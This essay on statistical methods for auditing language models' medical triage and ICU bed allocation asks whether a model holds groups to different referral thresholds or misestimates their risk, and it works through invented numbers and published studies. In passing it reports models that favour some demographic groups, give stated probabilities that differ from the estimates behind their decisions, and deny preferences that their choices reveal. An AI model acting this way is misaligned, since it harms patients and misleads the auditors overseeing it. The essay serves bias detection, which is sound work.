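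The model applies the same 10% threshold to everyone, but for women it acts on a lower risk estimate than the probability it states. A woman's stated probability must reach 15% before the model acts as if it were 10%. An auditor who fits a threshold to each group's stated probabilities will therefore find 10% for men and 15% for women, which correspond to cost ratios of 9:1 and about 5.7:1, and could mistake the difference for a double standard. Telling the model to use the same cost ratio for everyone would change nothing, because it already does.

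The error can also make equal treatment look unequal. If the model states a 12% risk for the man and 8% for the woman but acts as if both were at 12%, it refers both. The fitted threshold for women would be about 6.7%, and the model would appear to favour them.

It is not known how common such gaps are. Yamin and colleagues warn that fine-tuning or training on human preferences may systematically distort the probabilities a model states. For instance, training a model to avoid stereotypes could make its stated probabilities more equal across groups than the estimates behind its decisions.

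The two validity tests can miss this. In the first example, the hidden estimate for women is always two thirds of the stated one, so among women it adds no information and still rises with the stated probability. The model therefore passes both tests when the investigator runs them separately for each sex. Combining the sexes helps only if the stated probabilities are wrong for one of them. Suppose the model states 12% for 100 men and 100 women, and refers all the men and none of the women. If 12 men and 12 women have an emergency, the decisions add no information about the outcome and the model passes, but if 12 men and 8 women have one, the decisions add information that the first test would detect with enough patients.

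Smolin and Wilder's method includes both bets and medical decisions, and comparing them could help explain why a model requires a higher stated probability for women. A bet on whether a patient has kidney disease pays the same for a man as for a woman, so a stricter medical standard for women should not affect it. If the model also required a higher stated probability for women in the bets, a lower hidden estimate for women would be the more likely explanation. This inference is weaker for models whose bets already differ from their other decisions. Smolin and Wilder's main results combine all patients, but their patient profiles include sex and race or ethnicity, so an analyst could make this comparison with the same prompts.

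## How can a stricter threshold be told apart from a biased risk estimate?

A language model that refers fewer women than men at the same true risk may set a higher referral threshold for women, or it may use one threshold for everyone and underestimate women's risk. Records of decisions and outcomes can't distinguish these two faults, but risk probabilities elicited from the model can, provided that the model bases its decisions on them.

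Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web on 5 December 2026 found no study that had fitted separate thresholds by demographic group to a language model's triage decisions. The test that follows therefore combines published methods. Its separate questions about probability and decision are from the triage study by Yamin and colleagues, its regression is from Smolin and Wilder, and its check of calibration within groups is the usual one. The worked examples use invented numbers.

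### A regression for each group

The investigator collects the model's stated probability p and its decision for every patient, then fits the following curve separately for each group g:

logit Pr(refer) = a_g + b_g × logit(p).

This is Smolin and Wilder's equation with the stated probability in place of the latent belief. As before, b_g is the slope, and the threshold, at which the model refers half the time, is

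t_g = logit⁻¹(−a_g/b_g).

Yamin and colleagues use p instead of its log-odds. The threshold means the same thing in both versions, so an investigator can fit both and check whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

Log-odds spread out the low probabilities that matter in triage. On this scale, a step from 1% to 2% is about as large as a step from 10% to 18%. Stated probabilities of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, and Smolin and Wilder replace them with 0.01% and 99.99% when they fit their own model. A patient at 0.01% lies very far from the others in log-odds, so a few such answers could change the slope of the whole curve. The investigator should check whether leaving them out changes the threshold.

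Suppose b is 2 in both groups, and the threshold is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. Then a is 4.39 in A and 2.77 in B, and the cost ratios are 9:1 and 4:1. For a patient at 15%, the log-odds are −1.73, so the right-hand side is 4.39 − 3.47 = 0.92 in A and 2.77 − 3.47 = −0.70 in B. The model refers this patient 72% of the time in A and 33% in B. The table gives the same calculation for other patients.

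| Stated probability | Referred in group A | Referred in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 5% | 18% | 4% |
| 15% | 72% | 33% |
| 40% | 97% | 88% |
| 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

### Two explanations for one referral rate

The 33% can also arise without a double standard, if the model applies A's curve to everybody but outputs a probability of 7.3% for the patient in B. The log-odds of 7.3% are −2.54, so the log-odds of referral on A's curve are 4.39 − 2 × 2.54 = −0.69, which gives a referral rate of 33%.

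An audit of decisions alone finds 72% against 33% in both situations, but the elicited probabilities differ. Under the double standard, the elicited probability is 15% for both patients, and the fitted thresholds are 10% and 20%. Under the low estimate, the elicited probabilities are 15% and 7.3%, and both fitted thresholds are 10%.

A lower stated probability isn't necessarily wrong. To find out, the investigator needs to know which patients really had emergencies and can fit a second regression in each group:

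logit Pr(emergency) = c_g + d_g × logit(p).

If the model is calibrated, c is 0 and d is 1. Suppose instead that 15% of the patients in B whose risk the model estimates at 7.3% have an emergency. If d is 1, c is 0.81. Among 200 such patients, we would expect about 30 emergencies, compared with 15 if the model were right. If only about 15 of them have an emergency, group membership helps predict risk and the model is using it accurately, which is statistical discrimination.

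The same regression converts a threshold on stated probabilities into a threshold on true risk. In the example, a stated probability of 10% has log-odds of −2.20, and adding 0.81 gives −1.39, or a true risk of 20%. The model therefore refers patients in B only when their true risk is at least 20%, as it would under the double standard.

The calibration check can show whether risks differ between groups only if it uses data from real patients. In the test of ChatGPT Health, physicians assigned the same correct level of care to the male and female versions of each description. If a model states a lower probability for the female version, it will appear inconsistent when compared with the physicians' labels, even if women with those symptoms do have a lower risk.

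### When the label changes the diagnosis

The probability question has to concern the same event as the decision. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) shows what can go wrong otherwise. Wong gave three models the same account of two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, changing only the patient's age and sex. Each model answered each version 30 times. The table gives the share of answers that sent the patient to an emergency department.

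| Model | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 | Man, 38 | Woman, 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 7% | 93% | 73% |

At 65, each model referred men and women equally often. The models also rated severity from 1 to 10, and their average ratings were between 7 and 9 for every version. An analyst who treated these ratings as risk estimates would conclude that the models judged young men and women about equally ill but held the women to a higher threshold.

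The diagnoses suggest a different explanation. The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), which is raised pressure in the skull without a tumour or other identifiable cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women and mainly affects those of childbearing age. The models more often raised the possibility of a tumour for young men. Wong concludes that the label changes the diagnosis, and that the diagnosis then lowers the urgency.

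The diagnosis seems to be only part of the explanation for GPT-5.4-mini. At age 25, the model named IIH for 20 of the 30 women and 16 of the 30 men, and it sent 2 women and 20 men to the emergency department. Even if all 14 men without that diagnosis were sent, at least 6 of the 16 men with it were too, compared with at most 2 of the 20 women. The model may have estimated a higher tumour risk for men even when it named IIH, or it may have used a lower threshold for them. Wong did not ask for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

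Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause, because IIH can permanently damage eyesight. On that view, a model can be right that a young woman probably has IIH and still be wrong to give her a lower probability of needing emergency care. But Wong did not compare the answers with clinicians' decisions, and tested only one set of symptoms.

A label can also change a risk estimate directly. *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk* (Chan and Kwek, 2025), a pilot study, asked a small ChatGPT model which patients had higher cardiovascular risk. The model mostly chose men over women and Black patients over White patients. It rated the sexes equally when the prompt included depression, so the effect of a label can depend on the rest of the description.

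A model's risk estimates can be biased even when it isn't shown group labels. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) tested four models on records in which some fields tended to have different values in two groups, without showing the models who belonged to which group. The paper reports that all four models relied on these fields even when the fields predicted nothing. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when a statistical learner trained on the same 80 examples gave the fields no weight, and 21 points when the learner's reliance was 23. DeepSeek's reliance was therefore about right in the second case only because the fields happened to warrant about that much weight.

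A triage model with this fault could pass a calibration check in one hospital and fail it in another, and comparing matched pairs would not reveal the fault.

### Supplying the same probability for both patients

The investigator can also try to hold the risk estimate constant by adding a sentence to the decision prompt, such as "The probability that this patient needs emergency care has been estimated at 15%." If the model applies a stricter threshold to B, it should still refer patient A 72% of the time and patient B 33% of the time. If it only underestimated B's risk, it should now refer both 72% of the time.

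This works only if the sentence changes the estimate and nothing else. Yamin and colleagues tested that assumption in their study of cost ratios by giving models a reference probability for each patient. They predicted how much this would reduce the cost of each model's errors if the model adopted the new probability and kept its old costs. The correlation between the predicted and actual reductions was −0.26, so the probability did not simply replace the model's own estimate. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the predictions also used costs fitted to the new decisions, but part of that rise is automatic because the same decisions determined the actual reductions.

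Comparing the groups is still informative if the added sentence shifts both thresholds equally. But a model might use the same threshold for both groups when a stated risk makes the decision look like arithmetic, and different thresholds when patients only describe symptoms. A gap that remains after the risk is stated is therefore stronger evidence of different thresholds than a gap that disappears is of equal ones.

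The model may also combine the supplied number with its own estimate. Suppose it puts the patient in B at 7.3%, is told 15%, and gives the two equal weight on the log-odds scale. It then acts on 10.5% and refers the patient 53% of the time, compared with 72% in A. A gap of 19 percentage points remains although the threshold is the same. To detect this, the investigator can vary the supplied number and fit

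logit Pr(refer) = a_g + b_g × logit(supplied p) + k_g × logit(own p).

If k is close to zero, the model is relying on the supplied number. In the example, b and k are both 1, and the intercept is 4.39 in both groups, which correctly indicates equal thresholds.

Conversely, a stricter threshold can look like a biased risk estimate if the model's weighing of costs affects the probability it states. When Yamin and colleagues included various costs in the probability question, the answers moved by 11 percentage points for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 16 for DeepSeek R1 and 22 for Llama 4 Scout, compared with the usual 9 to 11 points between repeated answers. A model that applies a stricter threshold for referring women might similarly state lower probabilities for them. Leaving costs out of the probability question makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

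### How noise can imitate a double standard

Random error in the stated probabilities can make fitted thresholds differ between groups when the real thresholds are equal. Suppose a model uses a 10% threshold for everybody. The log-odds of the risks on which it acts are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and they average −1 in group A and −2 in group B (risks of 27% and 12%). Each stated probability contains a random error, and within each group 80% of the variance in the stated log-odds comes from differences in the risks on which the model acts.

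If the model states an unusually low probability for a patient in A, part of the reason is probably a downward error, so the estimate on which it acts is likely to be closer to the group's average. For a stated log-odds of s in a group with mean μ, the expected value of the underlying log-odds is

μ + 0.8 × (s − μ).

The fitted threshold is the s at which this equals −2.20, the log-odds of 10%. In group A, −1 + 0.8 × (s + 1) = −2.20 gives s = −2.50, or 7.6%. In group B, −2 + 0.8 × (s + 2) = −2.20 gives s = −2.25, or 9.5%. The model appears to have cost ratios of about 12:1 for A and 9.5:1 for B, although it uses 9:1 for both.

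In log-odds, the false gap is (1/0.8 − 1), or 0.25, times the difference between the groups' means. It doesn't depend on where the threshold is, and it always makes the group with the lower average risk appear to face the higher threshold. If only 55% of the variance were signal, the apparent thresholds would be 4.0% and 8.6%, a gap as wide in log-odds as the real one between 10% and 20%. Adding patients makes the false gap more statistically significant without shrinking it.

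In the study of cost ratios, Yamin and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points to the elicited probabilities, and the typical fitted ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. This suggests that a single ratio for all patients is robust to errors of that size, though the added errors were smaller than the differences between repeated answers. The result also provides little evidence about comparisons between groups whose average risks differ.

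Matched pairs remove the problem if the label leaves the model's risk estimates unchanged. The two groups then have the same distribution of estimates, so noise moves both fitted thresholds by the same amount. But suppose the label lowers every estimate in B by 0.81 in log-odds, as in the change from 15% to 7.3%, while A's mean is still −1. The fitted thresholds are then 7.6% for A and 9.2% for B, so a model that only underestimates B's risk also appears to have a small double standard. Wong's results suggest that labels can strongly affect a model's assessment, so an investigator can't assume that matching is enough.

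An investigator can correct for noise in the model's risk estimates by repeating the probability question. Within each group, the correlation between the log-odds of two independent answers estimates the share of the variance that is signal. The investigator can then replace each stated log-odds s with μ + 0.8 × (s − μ), where μ is the group's own mean and 0.8 is its signal share in the example, and refit the curve. Using the overall mean for both groups would leave the false gap in place, because it would change both groups' values in the same way. Averaging five answers per patient also reduces the noise. In the example, it raises the signal share from 80% to 95% and brings the fitted thresholds to 9.5% and 9.9%.

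The repeated answers must begin from fresh reasoning, because answers that follow the same passage of reasoning share some of the same error. Alternatively, the model can reason about the patient once, without naming a probability, and then give the probability and the decision in separate continuations of that passage. Smolin and Wilder found that answers from the same passage generally predicted each other better than answers from different passages did. However, the passage may already contain a recommendation, which would influence both answers.

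Repeating a question can't remove an error that its wording causes every time. To address such an error, the investigator can vary the question and infer one latent belief from the answers, as Smolin and Wilder did. Their method assumes a single distribution of beliefs across all cases, but a comparison between groups would need a separate distribution for each, for the same reason that the correction above needs separate means.

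The answer format can also affect a fitted threshold. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) tested models designed to choose among options and the base models they were built from. Changing only the order of the options changed the base models' top answers in 22% to 63% of cases, so the order of "yes" and "no" should vary at random. IBM's granite-switch picked a person in 61% of ambiguous questions about gender through its decision interface, but in 9% through its text interface. If an investigator obtained probabilities through one interface and decisions through another, the fitted threshold could reflect the difference between the interfaces.

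### How many patients does the test need?

Patients whose risk is near the threshold provide most of the information. In the first example, the referral rates in A and B differ by 38 percentage points for patients with a 15% risk and by less than one point for those with an 80% risk. If the slope is known and all patients have a risk near 15%, about 30 patients in each group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between thresholds of 10% and 20%. Detecting a difference between thresholds of 10% and 12% would take about 380 in each group, all with a risk near 11%.

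Most cases in a typical audit are not this close to the threshold. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on a range of requests. Many questions produced a near-certain yes or no, so the study also reports results for only the questions with an average chance of a yes between 5% and 95%. A triage investigator could run a small pilot to find the threshold, then choose more patients with stated probabilities near it.

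Decisions about borderline patients are also the least stable. *Instability Floors* (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 cases, with six possible actions per case. The agent's decision varied between runs in only 21 of the 96 combinations of case and action. Running a model several times on each borderline patient gives a better estimate of how often it refers that patient, but doesn't replace testing more patients. Wong's 30 runs per version measure the response to one set of symptoms fairly well, but they provide only one point on each group's curve.

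Investigators can reduce noise in matched pairs by using the same sampling seed for both versions, so that the model generates both responses from the same random draws. Young and Matthews did this in their audit of pain management. Their results were much less precise for opioid decisions than for pain ratings, so although the models rated the patients' pain the same, the audit could have missed a moderate double standard in prescribing.

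To show that the thresholds are equal, an investigator needs an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports such a test for rankings of job applicants, with a margin of 0.067 positions. After adding 12,000 ranked places, it could rule out any penalty larger than 0.052 positions. In its triage test, Black names changed the rating by 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.015 to +0.021. This is a precise estimate of the effect on ratings, but it does not show what thresholds the model applied.

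### Different slopes, many tests and pooled models

Equal thresholds don't imply equal treatment if the groups' curves have different slopes. Suppose both thresholds are 10%, but the slope is 2 in group A and 0.5 in group B. At 40% risk, the model refers 97% of A's patients and only 71% of B's. At 2% risk, it refers 3% of A's patients and 30% of B's. Group B has more missed emergencies and more unnecessary referrals, although patients in both groups have an even chance of referral at the same risk.

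An investigator who assumed a slope of 2 for both groups would misread these data, inferring a threshold of 3% from B's patients at 2% and a threshold of 30% from those at 40%. The analysis should therefore allow the slopes to differ, and an audit report should include the fitted referral rates at several probabilities as well as the thresholds.

A flatter curve for group B can mean that the model decides more erratically about these patients or that its stated probabilities for them are noisier. If noise is the cause, averaging several stated probabilities for each patient makes the curve steeper. If the curve stays flat, the decisions are probably less responsive to risk.

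Testing many models and prompts will produce some gaps by chance. The triage study by Yamin and colleagues covered 18 configurations, each with eight sets of instructions, giving 144 possible comparisons between women and men. Even if every threshold were equal, about seven comparisons would be significant at the 5% level. Adding a comparison by race would double that number. Picking out the largest gap also exaggerates its size, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* allows for this because its main demographic figure is the largest of twelve contrasts. It is better to name one main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple testing.

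Pooling the models would reduce the number of tests but could hide a gap between groups in a model's thresholds. If one model's thresholds are 10% for women and 20% for men, and another's are the reverse, the pooled data show no gap. The pooled curve is also flatter than either model's own curve because it mixes two thresholds.

The sex audit by Young and Matthews contains a similar case within one model. GPT-4.1 Nano was close to balanced overall, but among Asian patients it made 0.77 flips against women for each flip against men. Gemini 3 Flash's ratio ranged from 1.14 for Asian patients to 1.46 for Black patients. These differences are a reason to fit each model separately and to check whether a gap between the sexes is the same in each racial group, although flips are not thresholds.

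In the triage data that Yamin and colleagues released, each probability comes from a single answer per case and configuration. An analyst who used these data to fit thresholds by group would have to repeat the questions to measure the noise in the answers.

### Which results support which diagnosis?

In the table, B is the group with fewer referrals. The first column compares the model's stated probabilities for the two versions of a matched pair. The calibration column requires real patients with known outcomes.

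| Stated probabilities | Fitted thresholds | Emergencies in B | Both versions given the same probability | Best-supported diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Higher for B | As frequent as stated | Gap in referrals remains | Double standard |
| Lower for B | Equal | More frequent than stated | Gap disappears | Biased risk estimate |
| Lower for B | Equal | As frequent as stated | Gap disappears | Statistical discrimination with accurate estimates |
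| Lower for B | Higher for B, even after correction for noise | More frequent than stated | Gap shrinks but remains | Both a biased estimate and a double standard |
| Lower for B | Slightly higher for B, but equal after correction for noise | Either | Gap disappears | A difference in estimates, with noise imitating a double standard |
| Equal | Higher for B | Either | Gap disappears | A hidden lower estimate for B, or a double standard that the supplied number suppresses |
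| Equal | Equal, with a flatter curve for B | Either | B's referrals still respond less to risk | More erratic decisions about B |
| Any | Too imprecise to compare | Any | Any | None |

When both faults are present and the slopes are equal, the investigator can calculate how much each contributes. For two versions of the same patient,

logit Pr(refer A) − logit Pr(refer B) = b × [(logit p_A − logit p_B) + (logit t_B − logit t_A)].

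The first difference in the brackets comes from the risk estimates and the second from the thresholds. Suppose the model's stated risk is 15% for the patient in A and 10.5% for the patient in B, and its thresholds are 10% for A and 14.3% for B. Each difference is about 0.41, so each fault accounts for half the gap. The model refers the patient in A 72% of the time and the patient in B 33% of the time. Either fault alone would produce the same rates if it were twice as large. Correcting only the estimate or only the threshold for B would raise B's referral rate to 53%.

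## How does the test change when patients compete for one bed?

A language model that advises on referral can recommend it for every patient whose risk is above its threshold. When a model allocates a limited number of intensive care beds, admitting one patient may mean turning another away. The model may also rank patients by prognosis instead of urgency.

### A threshold that moves with demand

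Suppose a ward gives its beds to the patients with the best chances of surviving with intensive care. Ten patients need a bed, and their chances are 95%, 90%, 85% and so on down to 50%. With four beds, the last patient admitted has an 80% chance, so the threshold is 80%. With seven beds, the threshold falls to 65%. If the ward has four beds and three more patients arrive with a 90% chance each, the threshold rises to 90%.

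For referrals, the threshold depends on the cost ratio. When patients compete for one bed, the main harm in admitting one is that another goes without it, and the size of that harm depends on who else is waiting. A high threshold may therefore reflect only how busy the ward was.

As with police searches at night, busy periods can create a false gap between groups. Suppose the threshold is 60% on quiet nights and 80% on busy ones, and that 30% of the patients in group A and 70% of those in group B arrive on busy nights. The average threshold is then 66% for A and 74% for B, even though the ward applies the same threshold to both groups on any given night. To avoid this error, an investigator has to compare patients who competed for the same beds.

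The regression for yes-or-no decisions also needs to change, because it treats each decision as independent. If there are four beds for ten patients, a model that admits one more patient from A has to reject somebody else.

### Who gets the next bed?

An investigator can give a language model the same list of patients several times and change only the number of beds. The patient who gains a place when one bed is added is the marginal patient at that capacity. This is a proposed design, and the numbers in the table are invented. The three patients in group A have survival chances of 80%, 74% and 68%, and the three in group B have 77%, 71% and 65%.

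| Beds | Patient added if the model ranks by survival alone | Patient added if it also subtracts five points from B's chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 80% | A, 80% |
| 2 | B, 77% | A, 74% |
| 3 | A, 74% | B, 77% |
| 4 | B, 71% | A, 68% |
| 5 | A, 68% | B, 71% |
| 6 | B, 65% | B, 65% |

In the last column, the second bed goes to a patient in A with a 74% chance while a patient in B with a 77% chance is waiting, so the penalty must be more than three points. The patient in B then gets the third bed ahead of a patient in A with a 68% chance, so the penalty must be less than nine points. A list with more closely spaced chances would narrow this range.

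Testing at only one capacity could miss the penalty. With one, three or five beds, the model admits the same patients whether or not it penalises B. The penalty changes who is admitted only with two or four beds.

The design works only if no patient loses a place when a bed is added. If the model drops one patient and admits two others when a fourth bed becomes available, there is no single marginal patient. The investigator should present each number of beds in a separate conversation and shuffle the list of patients.

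Asking the model to rank everybody once could give a different result. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) had models allocate kidneys, either by choosing one candidate or by ranking all of them, and found that the method could significantly affect which demographic groups benefited.

With real patients, the investigator could compare how many of the added patients in each group survived, as in the marginal outcome tests of human decisions. However, hospital records show how patients fared with an intensive care bed only if they received one.

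### Choosing between two patients

A simpler version offers the model one bed and two patients, one from each group. The investigator states each patient's survival chance and varies the difference between them. Let d be the B patient's chance minus the A patient's, in percentage points. Suppose the model's choices fit the curve

logit Pr(choose the B patient) = 0.2 × d − 1.

| B's advantage in survival chance | B patient chosen |
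|---|---|
| −5 points | 12% |
| 0 points | 27% |
| 5 points | 50% |
| 10 points | 73% |
| 15 points | 88% |

When the two patients have the same prognosis, the model chooses the one from B only 27% of the time. The B patient needs a survival chance five points higher to be chosen half the time, because 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0. Those five points are an exchange rate between the groups, the survival chance the model gives up to put a patient from A in the bed. Across 100 pairs with survival chances of 60% for A and 65% for B, giving every bed to A would save about 60 people, and giving every bed to B about 65.

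The same five-point penalty can imply different exchange rates between lives. If the model is indifferent between a 60% chance of saving someone in A and a 65% chance of saving someone in B, its choices treat one survivor from A as worth about 1.08 survivors from B (65/60). If it is indifferent between 10% and 15%, one survivor from A is worth 1.5 from B. The investigator should therefore test pairs at several levels of survival and check whether the penalty is closer to a constant number of points or a constant ratio.

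The 27% alone does not determine the exchange rate. If the curve were 0.05 × d − 1, the model would still choose the B patient 27% of the time at equal prognosis, but B would need a 20-point advantage to be chosen half the time. Another model could always choose A in a tie but switch to B when B's prognosis is a tenth of a point better. An audit that uses only identical patients can't distinguish a strong preference from a tie-breaking rule.

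The order in which the patients are listed can also affect the model's choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and found that several strongly favoured one position. If the B patient always came second, a preference for the first option would look like a penalty against B. Each patient should therefore come first in half the trials, and the regression should include a term for position.

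The five-point gap is a double standard only if the model uses the stated survival chances. Suppose the prompt gives both patients a 60% chance, but the model chooses as if the B patient's chance were 55%. If it otherwise treats the groups equally, its curve is 0.2 × (d − 5), which equals 0.2 × d − 1. Its choices would be identical to those of a model with a double standard, but the fault would be in its estimate of B's prognosis.

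To check this, the investigator can show the model each patient separately and ask for the survival chance. An answer of 55% for the patient in B would suggest that the model doesn't accept the stated figure. An answer of 60% is less informative, because the model may be repeating the prompt. Bets on the two patients' survival, like those on kidney disease, would be another check.

### Survival, benefit and life-years

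One measure of prognosis is the patient's chance of surviving with a bed. Another is the benefit of the bed, which is that chance minus the chance of surviving without the bed. A third is life-years gained, which also depend on how long the patient would live after surviving. The three measures can favour different patients, as in this made-up pair.

| | Patient in A | Patient in B |
|---|---|---|
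| Survival with the bed | 60% | 65% |
| Survival without the bed | 30% | 35% |
| Benefit of the bed | 30 points | 30 points |
| Years of life after surviving | 20 | 10 |
| Expected life-years gained | 6 | 3 |

The patient in B should get the bed if we judge by survival with it. The two patients are equal if we judge by benefit, and the patient in A comes first if we judge by life-years gained.

An investigator who uses the wrong measure can therefore find a penalty that doesn't exist. Suppose every patient in B has a 35% chance of surviving without a bed, compared with 30% for every patient in A, and the model allocates beds by benefit and ignores group membership. B's advantage in benefit is always five points smaller than d, its advantage in survival with the bed, so the model's curve is again 0.2 × (d − 5), or 0.2 × d − 1. An investigator who compared only survival with the bed would infer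 a five-point penalty against B.

The prompt should therefore state survival with the bed, survival without it, and expected years of life afterwards, and the investigator should vary all three and include them in the regression. In the example, the coefficient would be 0.2 for a point of survival with the bed, −0.2 for a point of survival without it, and zero for the group term. A group term that remains after the regression includes the measure the model uses is better evidence of a double standard. The regression does not show whether a hospital ought to use survival, benefit or life-years.

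### A test with stated prognoses

*Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 on a similar choice. Person A's treatment had an 85% chance of success, and Person B's had either 82.5% or 78.75%. Each would gain about 20 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) if the treatment worked, where one QALY is a year in full health. Person A's expected gain was therefore 0.5 or 1.25 QALYs larger.

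Each model first gave two probabilities for how strongly it recommended each person. It then received one more sentence about both people, with a detail such as their sex or income, and answered again. In some trials, the two people competed for the last treatment slot, and in others the model only decided who should go first. The instructions told the models to focus on clinical considerations.

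All four models moved towards Person B when the sentence described B as a primary caregiver, a parent or from a lower-income background. The caregiver and income details led GPT-5-mini to favour Person B despite B's lower chance of success, often when the gap in success chance was 2.5 points and less often when it was 6.25 points. In further trials with a gap of 5 QALYs, equivalent to 25 points, the details had no meaningful effect. Describing Person A as male and Person B as female did not meaningfully change any model's recommendation.

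Gibson and colleagues did not calculate exchange rates, and their two main gap sizes are too few to fit a curve reliably. The answers also measured the strength of a recommendation rather than how often the model chose each patient, so 40% for Person B doesn't mean that the model would choose B in 40% of trials.

The models tended to choose Person B less often when the new sentence described B as an older adult and A as a younger one. This could be a penalty for age, but the models may also have treated a gain of 20 QALYs as unlikely for an older adult. They weren't asked whether they accepted that figure.

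The results also depended on whether a model could see its first answer. Gibson and colleagues compared the two setups for eight details and four models, using the smaller gap and the scheduling decision. Of the 32 comparisons, 16 differed significantly, and in 11 of these the model moved further towards B when its first answer was visible. Gibson and colleagues suggest that repeating a question with one new fact implies that the fact should matter. Including the group label from the start, in a new conversation for each pair, would avoid this cue.

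### Does dividing the decision among agents help?

*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a disaster in which patients arrived over time and competed for hospital beds. The two patients in each matched pair differed in nationality, religion, body type or an indirect clue such as phone brand. In one condition, GPT-4o-mini assessed each patient, allocated the bed and checked its own decision in a single step. In the other, nine agents, each a separate instance of the same model, divided the work. Four assessed patients, three allocated beds and two audited the decisions.

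The simulation also varied whether arrivals rose over time, whether there were five or eight beds at the start, and how many decisions the auditors could review. Across 192 runs and 2,304 pairs, paired patients had different outcomes in 79 of 1,152 pairs (6.9%) with one agent and 70 of 1,152 (6.1%) with nine. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to 2.8 percentage points, so the study found no clear effect of dividing the decision.

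In the nine-agent condition, independent auditors missed 18% of the unequal outcomes when they could review everything and 44% when they could review only one decision per time step. They missed more under the limit mainly because they reviewed fewer cases. By contrast, the single agent almost never objected to its own decisions.

The 6% to 7% rates are weak evidence of bias, because Arslan doesn't report how often identical patients would have had different outcomes by chance. When 48 simulations were rerun with the same patients but a different order of audits, the number of unequal pairs fell from 32 to 24, judging by the published percentages. Some of that drop may be noise, though the new audit order could also have affected later decisions.

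Scarcity can produce unequal outcomes without any bias. If one bed is left and both patients in a pair need it, one must go without. If they arrive at different times, the ward may fill up in between. Arslan attributes every difference within a pair to the demographic detail, but the paper doesn't describe a safeguard against these effects or report which groups lost beds. If only scarcity and random timing caused the unequal outcomes, each group should lose beds about equally often.

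Arslan combined the results for five and eight beds, and the combined results don't show whether a group penalty appears at only one capacity. Because patients in a pair always had the same severity, the simulation can't provide an exchange rate. Arslan also tested only GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model than those Gibson and colleagues tested.

Arslan took the idea of the pairs from *KillBench* (2026), in which the company White Circle had 15 models choose one of four people who were identical except for one attribute. An unbiased model would choose each person about 25% of the time, but every model departed from this rate in some comparisons. Like other audits of identical patients, the test can't show how large a clinical advantage would outweigh a model's preference.

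The answer format also determined whether some models chose at all. According to White Circle, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 99% of the questions about whom to rescue when it could answer freely, but none when it had to use a fixed format. Its choices in the fixed format may therefore be weak evidence of what it would do in an ordinary conversation.

### Exchange rates from abstract choices

The idea of an exchange rate between groups in a language model comes mainly from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave models two possible outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved in two countries, and asked which "implied state of the world" the models would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B".

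The researchers used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that represents how strongly the model prefers it. They allowed for inconsistent answers by treating each utility as normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

Pr(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For each group, they then fitted the curve

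U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

to the utilities of saving different numbers of people, N. Two numbers of lives have equal value to the model when their utilities are equal. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

Small differences in utility can produce large exchange rates if the model hardly responds to the number of lives. Suppose a is the same for two countries and their values of b differ by 0.23. The exchange rate is then exp(0.23/a), which is about 1.3 if a is 1 but 10 if a is 0.1.

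In these choices, the people in each option are certain to be saved, so the model has no survival chance to misjudge or disbelieve. But a question about states of the world isn't clearly a decision about whom to save, because it doesn't say what happens to the people in the other option. A model might instead choose the outcome that seems like better news. The resulting exchange rate therefore can't be converted into points of survival chance or used to predict who would get a bed.

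Another difficulty is that the result can depend on whether the model is forced to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives for 11 countries with GPT-4o, using rating scales. The model chose "No preference" in every comparison when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but again favoured some countries over others when it had none. The study reproduced the unequal preferences but did not test the ten-to-one ratio, because it averaged the ratings instead of calculating exchange rates.

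*Mind the Gap* (2026) found that allowing neutral answers had a similar effect across 24 models. When asked about their preferences, the models answered "Equal Preference" or "Depends" 48% to 100% of the time. It concludes that a forced choice often hides uncertainty or indifference.

A neutral answer doesn't prove that a model would treat patients equally, because the model can't give one bed to two people. Mazeika and colleagues also point out that a model may deny favouring a country when asked directly, even if its choices show a pattern. An investigator could add a lottery as a third option in the bed question. An indifferent model could then choose the lottery when the two patients have the same prognosis. If a model kept choosing the patient in A, its preference would be harder to dismiss as a product of the forced choice.

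Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities were strongly correlated across seven languages and several wordings of the question. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but a correlation across many different outcomes can stay high even when the smaller differences between countries change, and those differences determine the exchange rates.

Wang and colleagues later confirmed the broader finding that more capable models have stronger and more consistent preferences. Their models had to begin the task they chose, so the choice had a consequence. But the models chose between tasks like sorting lists and answering questions, so the results don't confirm the exchange rates between lives.

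## Can triage with equal thresholds still be unfair?

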